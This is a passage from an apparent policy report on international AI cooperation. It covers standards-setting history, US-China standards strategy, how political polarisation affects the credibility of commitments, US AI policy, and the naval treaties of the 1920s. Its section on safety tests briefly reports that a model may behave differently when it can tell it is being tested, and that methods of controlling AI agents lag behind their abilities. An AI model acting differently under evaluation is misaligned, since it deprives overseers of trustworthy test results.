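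B's refusal also makes sense only if it reduces A's gain. Suppose other countries will adopt A's standard anyway, so that A gains 3 whatever B does. If B stays out, its government values the result at −3*w*. If B joins, the value is 2 − 3*w*, which is higher no matter how nationalist the government is. Büthe and Mattli describe this kind of pressure in practice. Large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base their regulations on international standards, so American firms have to meet those standards or lose access to fast-growing markets.

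Political scientists have long disagreed about how much states care whether others gain more from cooperation. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Snidal defends his result that worries about others' gains matter less as the number of states grows. Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument that states frequently pass up cooperation for fear that others will gain more. Few states lead in AI. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Even on Snidal's view, those two should watch each other's gains closely.

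### How much people mind a rival's gain

Nobody has measured *w* for a government, but two experiments on trade give some idea of how ordinary Americans think. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek 2022) reports a survey of 1,733 people in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some of them considered a plan to remove import limits that would benefit both countries, and half of this group also read that the other country would gain significantly more. This lowered support, on a scale from 0 to 6, from 4.4 to 3.7 when the partner was China. When the partner was an unnamed country, support fell only from 4.9 to 4.6, which could be chance. The concern about China's gains was particularly strong among nationalists, defined as those who agreed that people should support their country even when it is wrong.

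Average support for the deal with China was still above the midpoint of the scale. People disliked coming second, but on average they didn't dislike it enough to give up the gain.

The simple model predicts support less accurately when one side loses. If people subtracted the other side's gain from their own, they would welcome the other side's losses. Yeung and Quek asked the remaining respondents about import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. Support fell when people read that the foreigners would lose more than Americans gained, even when the foreigners were Chinese (from 3.4 to 2.8).

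In a 2013 survey of 2,350 Americans, Mutz and Kim (2017, *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*) kept the American job gains from a trade policy constant and varied whether the partner country gained or lost jobs. This made no difference to support for the policy in the full sample, but people who saw trade as a contest between countries preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Yeung and Quek suspect that rivalry and reluctance to harm foreigners cancelled each other out in the full sample.

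These experiments concern tariffs and jobs, which voters hear about constantly. Very few voters follow standards committees, so the attitudes of officials and companies probably matter more there than public opinion does.

### Power and organisation

Büthe and Mattli tested whether national power decides which standards win. If it did, American and European companies should do about equally well, since the two economies are roughly the same size. Their survey in 2001 and 2002 received 1,385 responses from companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. Among European firms, 93% agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. American firms also reported more often that a proposed standard differed from their current practice, so they had more to change if it passed.

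The researchers attribute the gap to how each side organises standard-setting at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes on news from ISO and IEC and works out a common position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations, many of which rely on income from selling their own standards and share what they know only with their members. By the public enquiry, a firm's last chance to change a draft, 83% of European firms typically knew about the draft, compared with just under 70% of American firms. Very few firms on either side often asked their government to intervene.

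Accounting is a useful comparison. Büthe and Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that American interests usually prevail in international financial standards, because American institutions in that field do pass on information and present a single position. The United States is equally powerful in both fields, so organisation explains the difference better than power does.

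If a government stayed away from international standards committees to defend its sovereignty, its companies would lose their influence over the standard and still have to meet it abroad. A nationalist government that understood this would send more experts to the committees.

The survey is old, though. It covered industries such as chemicals and steel but no Chinese firms, and few governments then treated standards as a strategic matter. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a more recent dissertation, argues that political and strategic motives do drive ISO's work and that standards can help a country achieve technological sovereignty. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a state can use its power to secure the early involvement that Büthe and Mattli think decides the outcome. It can cover companies' travel costs, train experts and settle a national position in advance.

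### Telegraphs and screw threads

The first big test of agreeing on one technical standard came in an age of nationalist wars, when twenty states, nearly all European, signed a treaty in Paris on 17 May 1865 that created the International Telegraph Union. According to *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, a history by the union's successor, ITU, they adopted Morse code and its instruments, simplified their charges, and set prices for cross-border messages in French francs. Until then, as ITU explains elsewhere, clerks had to stop messages at borders and translate them into the next country's system.

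Denmark signed alongside Prussia and Austria, which had defeated it in a war the year before. Prussia and Austria fought each other in 1866, the first year the treaty was in force, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870. The union outlasted both wars. Armies used telegraphs too, so a technology's military value does not by itself prevent a common standard.

Unlike many technologies, the telegraph made it hard for one country to take most of the benefit, because a message between Paris and Berlin was worth something at both ends. The signatories also promised not to interfere in each other's decisions on anything except the international telegraph service. Britain stayed out because private companies ran its telegraphs and the treaty needed the signatures of state authorities, a reason unrelated to nationalism.

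National standards bodies founded a second organisation, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), in 1926. It worked mainly on mechanical engineering, such as screw threads and the fit of machine parts. According to Petró Turza and Guisse, it kept going through the nationalist 1930s and stopped in 1942. By then a world war was under way, which would have interrupted travel and correspondence whatever the members' politics. ISA's history therefore gives little support to the idea that nationalism alone stops technical work. Its deeper weakness was that most of its members used metric units, while Britain and the United States, which measured in inches, took little part.

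According to ISO, the Allies set up a new coordinating committee in 1944, and delegates from 25 countries met in London in October 1946 to plan what became ISO. Germany and Japan joined in the early 1950s, so within about a decade of ISA's collapse, engineers from both sides of the war were working in the same committees again.

### Colour television, plugs and skis

European governments failed to agree on a single standard for colour television. In the 1960s France promoted its own system, SECAM, against West Germany's PAL and the older American system. President Charles de Gaulle treated SECAM as a matter of national prestige and independence from American technology. In March 1965, just before an international meeting in Vienna that was supposed to choose a single European system, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would use SECAM. The Vienna meeting ended without agreement,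 and so did another in Oslo the following year. Most of Western Europe chose PAL, while France, the Soviet Union and much of Eastern Europe chose SECAM.

Nationalism clearly contributed here, but countries also lost little by failing to agree. Most viewers watched domestic channels on domestic sets, and broadcasters could convert programmes from one system to the other. Separate systems also helped protect each country's television manufacturers from foreign competition. In the worked example, both sides got nothing without an agreement. If B can instead get 1 from going its own way, it refuses the first deal once *w* exceeds 1/3 rather than 2/3 (assuming that A then gains nothing). A moderately nationalist government would therefore reject a standard it would have accepted if it had more to lose without an agreement.

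Countries can fail to agree on a standard for reasons other than nationalism. Household plugs, for example, still differ even between countries that use the same voltage. Büthe and Mattli explain that nobody has found a design that fits more than a few countries' sockets while keeping current levels of safety, and that a switch would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets. People would object to rewiring their homes even if no politician appealed to national feeling.

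Some national standards exist mainly to keep foreign products out. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer-safety body adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. The official reason was that Japanese snow was "different". The United States and European governments began a trade dispute and the Japanese withdrew the standard, but by then the ski season was practically over. Safety is a convenient justification for protecting an industry because outsiders can't dismiss it without examining the technical claim. They could check the claim about snow fairly easily, but checking a claim about an AI model would be much harder.

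### Huawei and the empty chairs

In May 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to an export control list, which meant that anyone sharing American technology with it needed a licence. Under American law, "technology" includes technical information that an engineer explains aloud in a meeting. Huawei was a major participant in the committees writing standards for 5G mobile networks, so American engineers risked breaking the law by answering its questions.

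Published information was exempt, but companies could not be sure which meetings were open enough for the exemption to apply. Some American firms stopped contributing or stayed away, while Huawei's engineers kept attending. In June 2020 the same administration changed the rule so that companies could share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. The Biden administration extended the exception to other listed organisations in 2022.

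The administration kept Huawei on the list and gave up only the part of the policy that had weakened American firms in the committees. This fits Büthe and Mattli's view that companies have to be present early to have influence. How much the United States lost in those thirteen months is unclear, because nobody can observe the standards its engineers would otherwise have helped to write. The episode suggests that export controls can accidentally disrupt technical cooperation, even when a government wants its companies to take part.

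### AI standards at ISO and in Europe

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. The American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing, and its first chairman was a Huawei employee based in the United States. It carried on through the US-China trade war and the addition of Huawei to the US Entity List, and has since published standards on vocabulary and risk management, as well as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

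Büthe and Mattli distinguish product standards, which specify a product's design or performance, from standards for managing an organisation. Much of SC 42's best-known work is about management. That makes agreement easier, since a rule about keeping records and assigning responsibility does not favour an American model over a Chinese one. It also limits what the standards can achieve, because a company can manage itself well and still release a dangerous model.

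The EU needs more specific standards than ISO/IEC 42001, which mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, because the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The EU therefore wrote separate standards for a reason unrelated to national rivalry. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, formed a joint committee called JTC 21 to write them. Once the Commission has formally cited one of these standards, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted the approval of the first JTC 21 standard among the year's successes.

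Concerns about sovereignty have still affected the European process, even though the EU is hardly a nationalist government. In 2022 the EU, worried about outsiders writing its rules, changed its law so that only national standards bodies could take the key decisions on standards requested by the Commission. Companies, including the European branches of foreign ones, had previously been able to vote directly at ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards organisation.

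### American and Chinese strategies

Chinese leaders want China both to use international standards and to have more influence over them. A national plan from 2021 called for a larger Chinese role in international standards bodies and aimed to incorporate more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025.

American strategy has changed more in tone than in substance. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy promised to support standards led by private companies and to increase American participation in international bodies. The Trump administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* was more combative and called on the government to counter Chinese influence in those bodies, which it could only do by taking part. The administration would also find it hard to leave ISO, because America's member is ANSI, a private organisation. Most other rich countries are also represented by private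 organisations. This gives ISO some protection from nationalist governments that an intergovernmental body lacks.

Where countries develop standards may matter more than whether they all take part. ITU's members are governments, which suits a state that directs its companies' work on standards. Tanner and colleagues report that at an ITU summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating and benchmarking AI models. If Chinese testers developed their methods there while American testers worked through NIST and ISO, the two countries' methods could diverge without anyone rejecting a common standard. China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization could become another such venue.

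An open split is most likely over standards for AI agents, which need agreed ways to call tools, exchange messages with other agents, and prove who they are acting for. Participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might split on these standards, but the published summary gives no reasons and is weak evidence. Meanwhile, some companies have moved toward a common standard. In 2025, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all added support for the Model Context Protocol, a method of connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic released in 2024. According to the same summary, some firms now combine American and Chinese models, and those firms would have to deal with any incompatibility.

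*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems work together, from regulatory interoperability, in which different countries' rules overlap enough to make trade easier. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI agents technically interoperable. Countries are more likely to divide over the rules on identity and security. A government may accept a foreign message format but refuse to let a foreign authority vouch for the agents that use domestic banks and power grids.

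### Which safety tests are ready for a standard

Institutes can already standardise much of how they run and report a test, including the terms they use, the settings they record and how they calculate uncertainty. The Network's guidance covers some of this. The gains are spread fairly evenly, as they were with the telegraph.

Suppose an agent in the earlier bank-details test leaks the details in 15 of 300 attempts, a rate of 5%. A standard statistical formula gives a likely range of roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. Two countries can agree on that calculation today, but they have no scientific basis yet for agreeing on whether 5% is acceptable, or on how much higher the rate would be against a determined attacker with weeks to try.

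The hardest questions are about what a test result means outside the test. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Tanner and colleagues note that both the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel's report found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The UN panel also concluded that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lagged behind the agents' abilities.

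Rapid AI progress makes this worse. The panel estimated that agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months. An ISO standard can take three years, enough time for five to nine doublings. If a committee started with a test that was challenging for agents, their capacity would be roughly 35 to 500 times greater by the time ISO published it. Committees can partly avoid this problem by standardising the procedure and letting institutes replace the tasks.

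Even settled science would not guarantee that countries accept each other's tests. Crash testing is a far more mature science than AI evaluation, and American and European experts were among those who agreed on a common side-impact crash-test dummy in 2004. But in 2010, Büthe and Mattli reported that American and European regulators still used different dummies, so carmakers had to run at least two sets of tests.

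Nationalism has more influence inside standards committees when the science is unsettled. ISO requires countries to give technical reasons for their objections, which works well when engineers can check those reasons, for example by measuring whether a plug overheats. Engineers can't yet measure how much dangerous capability a model can safely have, so a government that wants a threshold to suit its own companies will have little trouble finding a technical argument for it.

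## Keeping promises across changes of government

Countries that share a technical standard have little reason to abandon it, whoever wins the next election. But limits and reporting duties depend on promises, and a government can't be sure its successors will keep them. If a country's two main parties disagree sharply about an agreement, its partners have to judge whether one party will keep a deal the other made.

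### The argument and an example

A country's partner in an agreement often takes on most of the burden early and receives the benefits over many years. Polarisation makes the country's next government more likely to withdraw before those benefits outweigh the burden. A partner that foresees this will offer less or stay out, even if both countries would gain from an agreement that lasted.

Suppose the partner gives up 10 units of value to join an agreement and gains 4 in every four-year term that the agreement lasts. It joins at the start of a term, so it is sure of the first 4. Each later election ends the agreement with probability *q*. The chance of the agreement reaching a second term is 1 − *q*, a third (1 − *q*)², and so on. The expected benefit is 4 × [1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + …], which equals 4/*q*. The partner expects a net gain only if 4/*q* is more than 10, so it joins only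 when *q* is below 0.4.

Polarisation can raise *q* above that limit even if governments change no more often than before. Suppose the presidency changes party at half of all elections. If the incoming party withdraws half the time, *q* is 0.25, the expected benefits are 16 and the partner gains 6. If the incoming party always withdraws, *q* is 0.5, the benefits are 8 and the partner loses 2.

The partner could also propose a thinner agreement that costs 3 and yields 2 per term.

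| *q* | Partner's gain from the full agreement | Partner's gain from the thinner one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 |

The partner prefers the full agreement when *q* is 0.25 and the thinner one when *q* is 0.5. Polarisation may therefore lead to weak agreements more often than to no agreement, and a count of agreements would not distinguish weak ones from full ones.

This simplified example treats withdrawal as final, although countries sometimes return. It also keeps *q* constant, although an agreement that has survived one hostile government will probably survive the next. Finally, it counts distant terms as much as near ones. If the partner valued each term at 90% of the one before, it would join only when *q* was below one third.

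The timing of the partner's contributions matters most. If it could contribute 2.5 per term instead of 10 at the start, it would gain 1.5 in every term and should join whatever *q* is. The argument therefore applies much better to some kinds of AI cooperation than to others. Two institutes that exchange testing methods contribute little before they benefit, and they keep what they have learned if the exchange stops. A country that persuades its developers to delay a model cannot recover the lost months.

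### Foreign trust and treaty withdrawals

In October 2018, the political scientist Rachel Myrick surveyed 2,008 British adults to test whether American polarisation makes an ally's citizens trust the United States less (*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, 2022). One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

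Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for joining future agreements with the United States by 0.18 points and lowered ratings of the country as a reliable future partner by 0.22 points. By another calculation, it made people 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. It did not significantly affect whether they expected American help if Britain's security were threatened. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six ratings.

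This pattern fits the argument, because *q* depends on how much policy would change after an election, not on how much the parties hate each other. The effects are small, but the treatment was only a few sentences about a country on which most Britons already had opinions. Myrick also ran a version of the survey with 150 Members of Parliament, and reports that thinking about polarisation lowered respondents' evaluations of the United States in both surveys.

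A newer study by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that American polarisation reduces foreign trust whichever party controls the White House or Congress, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. This makes it less likely that British respondents in 2018 were simply thinking of Donald Trump.

Government behaviour is better evidence of distrust than polls are, because people can tell a pollster that they distrust the United States without any consequences for themselves. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, studied what happens after a country leaves a treaty. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, and the main analysis uses 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave. For each case, Schmidt counted how many of the departing country's other treaties the remaining members went on to join, and compared this with the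 count for similar countries outside the treaty.

The remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties over the next seven years. In a typical case, 25 members made 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368. Their ratifications had not been falling before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating for some other reason. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

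That last result does not fit the commitment argument well. Outsiders can learn as much about a country's reliability from a public withdrawal as members can, so if partners calculated as the example assumes, outsiders should pull back too. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal mainly damages relations with the countries that experienced the broken promise. But outsiders may have already known about the country's politics, or they may have responded with thinner treaties, which would not appear in the count of ratifications. The data also cover withdrawals by many kinds of countries for many reasons, so they show that broken promises have consequences, but not that polarisation causes countries to break them.

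Schmidt also found that exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human-rights treaties did not. If that still holds, the American exits from the Paris climate agreement should have done little damage to cooperation on AI. Leaving an agreement about AI with military or commercial value could do more damage.

### The Iran and Paris agreements

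In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the EU to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama doubted that he could get a treaty past the Republican-controlled Congress, so he made the agreement on his own authority (Foreign Affairs, 2018). Before receiving the main sanctions relief in January 2016, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete.

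Iran knew that a later US president might abandon the nuclear deal. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans sent Iran's leaders an open letter warning that the agreement might not outlast Obama's presidency. The letter seemed intended to strengthen the deal's opponents in Tehran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In The Atlantic's *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy* (2020), a former American negotiator recalls an Iranian diplomat asking why a different administration wouldn't abandon the agreement. The American replied, without much conviction, that the system would uphold it if everyone complied. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

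Moderate opposition at home can help a negotiator. A president can ask foreign negotiators for better terms by telling them that Congress will reject the current ones. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) points out that this advantage disappears under extreme polarisation. If the opposition will reject any deal, foreign negotiators can't win its support with concessions.

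Iran signed anyway, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. Sanctions relief came fairly soon and Iran could rebuild much of what it had given up, which probably helped. In 2019 it began to exceed the limits. Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the agreement but failed, because a return needed Iran's consent as well as a new American president. By April 2026 the two countries were at war. Myrick hesitates to blame the withdrawal for the war, since nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had stayed.

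The Paris climate agreement has been easier to leave and rejoin. The United States joined in 2016 under Obama, left in 2020 under Trump, returned in 2021 under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump. The presidency changed parties three times in that period, and each time the new administration reversed its predecessor's policy on the agreement.

No other country left the Paris Agreement after Trump first announced the American withdrawal in 2017. They had risked little by joining, since each country sets its own target. American politics was one reason for this design. In the final hours of the Paris talks, negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in a clause on emission cuts by rich countries, because a legal duty would have forced Obama to ask the Senate for approval. The result looks much like the thinner agreement in the example. It has survived two American withdrawals, but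 it requires less of its members than many of them wanted.

### Treaties, executive agreements and statutes

Presidents can make a promise to another country in several legal forms, and the form affects how easily a successor can break it. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* sets out the three main types of agreement, all of which are binding under international law.

| Form | Who approves it | Who can end it |
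|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of both houses of Congress | Disputed |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same bodies, by passing another law |

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz has argued that polarisation makes treaties harder to conclude, because fewer members of Congress will support a president from the other party. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, his article *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* also warns that commitments to allies and adversaries become harder to make when policy swings with each new administration. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a disability-rights treaty modelled on American law,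 five votes short of the required two-thirds. All 38 votes against it came from Republicans.

According to Nyarko, the Senate approved 19 treaties in Obama's eight years as president, while Obama concluded 524 executive agreements in the first four. Polarisation can't explain that whole gap, because presidents have made most international agreements without the Senate's approval for many decades, as Hathaway notes in *The Death of Article II Treaties?*, and many of those agreements cover routine business.

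Nyarko also followed 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and found that treaties stayed in force longer than executive agreements, but the legal form may not be the reason. Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that governments often intend executive agreements to be short. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four successive deals to supply Taiwan with farm products. Nyarko's method would treat each expiry as the end of a commitment, although the cooperation continued. A short agreement that both sides expect to renew may suit a fast-changing technology better than a permanent one.

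Making the Iran deal a treaty would probably not have stopped Trump from leaving it, as The Monkey Cage's *If the Iran deal had been a Senate-confirmed treaty* (2018) argues. After he left, some Republicans argued that he was free to do so because Obama had never made the deal a treaty. But Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, George W. Bush left a treaty limiting missile defences, and Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, all without a Senate vote.

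A statute gives partners more protection, because a president can't repeal one alone. This is one reason Hathaway thinks presidents would find it harder to leave an agreement Congress has approved by law than a treaty, though other lawyers doubt it. In 2023 Congress also used a statute to protect a treaty directly, barring presidents from leaving NATO without a new law or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

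Polarisation makes statutes harder to pass but also harder to repeal. Republicans promised for years to repeal Obama's health-care law but failed in 2017, when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Even so, a president who dislikes a law can enforce it weakly or ask Congress to cut its funding.

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that agreements with no legal force increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The Bletchley Declaration and the Network's mission statement are both nonbinding, so a new government can ignore them without formally withdrawing.

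### Whether voters punish broken promises

Many political scientists believe that democracies keep their promises better than other governments do. Leaders who break agreements risk losing votes, and courts and legislatures make sudden policy changes harder. If that is right, the value of *q* in the commitment argument is too high.

The overall record gives this objection some support. Schmidt's data contain 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications, fewer than one exit per hundred ratifications. The data cover dictatorships as well as democracies, so they don't isolate the effect of elections, but they show that a *q* of 0.5 is far from normal and can describe only the few agreements that parties fight over.

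For those few, electoral punishment looks weak. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to invented crises, with half imagining Kamala Harris as president and half imagining Trump. They tended to approve of a response when their own party's president chose it and to disapprove of the same response when the other party's president did. A leader who breaks a predecessor's promise will therefore mostly anger people who would have voted for the other side anyway.

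Reactions to the Paris withdrawal fit this pattern. The Republicans whom Arias and Bassan-Nygate surveyed seem to have followed Trump instead of punishing him.

Voters may still protect promises that both parties value. Myrick notes that American parties disagree less about foreign policy than parties do in many other democracies, including South Korea and Israel. Whether AI agreements survive changes of government will therefore depend partly on whether AI becomes as partisan as climate policy.

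### American and British AI policy

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful AI models to notify the US government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Any foreign government that had relied on American officials receiving those results lost that assurance.

The American AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and changed its mission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. CAISI was to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess rival countries' models, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. It kept working with the developers that had signed testing agreements under Biden, and later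 added others. The work based on voluntary agreements lasted longer than the legal duty to report.

Britain's institute also changed its name, but a change of governing party doesn't explain this well. A Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change moved its focus away from bias and free speech and toward weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

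Trump's own policy changed again in 2026 without an election. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the administration had dismissed national-security worries about AI for months, then shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber abilities in April. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

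In the same order, Trump criticised Biden's constraints on AI developers and ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. The two presidents' policies are closer than that criticism suggests. Both wanted the government to learn about dangerous models early, though Biden required developers to report and Trump relies on their consent.

The order gives foreign partners little to rely on. It has no provision for sharing access or results with other countries' institutes, and the administration imposed export controls on new Anthropic models in the same month. Tanner and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the new framework will connect with CAISI's testing. The next president could also revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

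Congress could make some of this more durable. On 23 July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These would be duties under American law rather than promises to other countries, but foreign institutes could read the reports.

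The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that blocking state laws would make it do more harm than good.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. By early December, members had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of advanced models; and a draft SAFE AI Act with one Republican backer. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Bills that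 have not passed when the old Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Any law the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. That makes a new law less likely, but any that is enacted will start with support from both parties, which the Iran deal never had. A later government would have less reason to repeal it, so foreign partners could set *q* lower.

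Agreement between Republicans and Democrats might still disappoint America's partners. Myrick names investment in technological competitiveness as one of several areas of foreign policy where the two parties still cooperate. If they agree on AI because both want to stay ahead of China, American promises could last longer but offer other countries less.

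## Naval limits and disarmament talks, 1921 to 1936

Japan signed treaties limiting its navy in 1922 and 1930, while elected politicians were gaining control of its government. In 1934, after army officers and assassins had driven the political parties from power, it gave notice that it would withdraw. This is the clearest precedent for an arms-control agreement strained by the decay of democracy in a member state. It isn't quite democratic backsliding as defined earlier, because Japan's elected governments did not do most of the damage to its democracy.

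### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three scrap ships. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), he offered to give up 30 American ships, finished and unfinished, totalling 846,000 tons, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000.

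Five countries signed a treaty the following February. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets ceilings for capital ships and aircraft carriers. Capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers, were warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a caliber above 8 inches. Aircraft carriers were warships of more than 10,000 tons built only to carry aircraft.

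| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The capital-ship ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

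The United States gave up a fleet it could have afforded more easily than its rivals could. Britain gave up its naval supremacy, though Hall argues in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) that American industry would have ended it anyway. Japan publicly accepted a lower rank and, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, abandoned fourteen capital ships that were incomplete or only planned.

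Many Japanese officers had wanted 70% of American strength rather than 60%. Their planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, the United States would have 1.43 times as much as Japan, so on paper Japan could defend itself. At 60%, the United States would have 1.67 times as much, which was more than the planners thought an attacker needed.

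Geography made the real naval balance much better for Japan. The treaty barred new American and British fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. Hall concludes that this assured Japan of superiority in the waters off China.

The treaty restricted other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but left a large gap by not limiting their number, so navies built cruisers right up to those limits. The signatories had to tell one another the dimensions of each new capital ship and carrier and when they began building it, but none had a right to inspect another's ships.

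### The London treaty of 1930

Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser limits at a conference in Geneva in 1927, then settled many of their differences before the five powers met again in London. The 1930 treaty, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and set ceilings on smaller ships for three of the five powers.

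| | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

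Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan got almost all of the first demand and much less of the other two.

The negotiators softened the heavy-cruiser limit by delaying American construction. The United States planned to have only 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers by 1935 and could not complete the next one before 1936. Until then, Japan's 108,400 tons would be 72% of the American tonnage. The shortfall that enraged Japanese nationalists would therefore appear only in the treaty's last year.

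France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. Italy wanted equality with France, and France refused. To protect the three powers that did accept the limits, the treaty let any of them exceed its ceiling if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened its security. The other two could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

### Who had the right to set Japan's naval strength

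Hamaguchi Osachi, Japan's prime minister, led the Minseitō, one of the country's two main parties. He wanted friendly relations with the United States and lower public spending, and his party won the February 1930 election outright. On 1 April his cabinet agreed to the London compromise, and the emperor approved it.

Admiral Katō Hiroharu, chief of the Naval General Staff, had tried to see the emperor first, but a court official delayed him until 2 April. According to the National Diet Library, Katō tried to get the emperor to block the treaty. But Hattori (2021), in *Japan at War and Peace*, finds that he only wanted the emperor to hear his concerns and did not actively try to overturn the decision.

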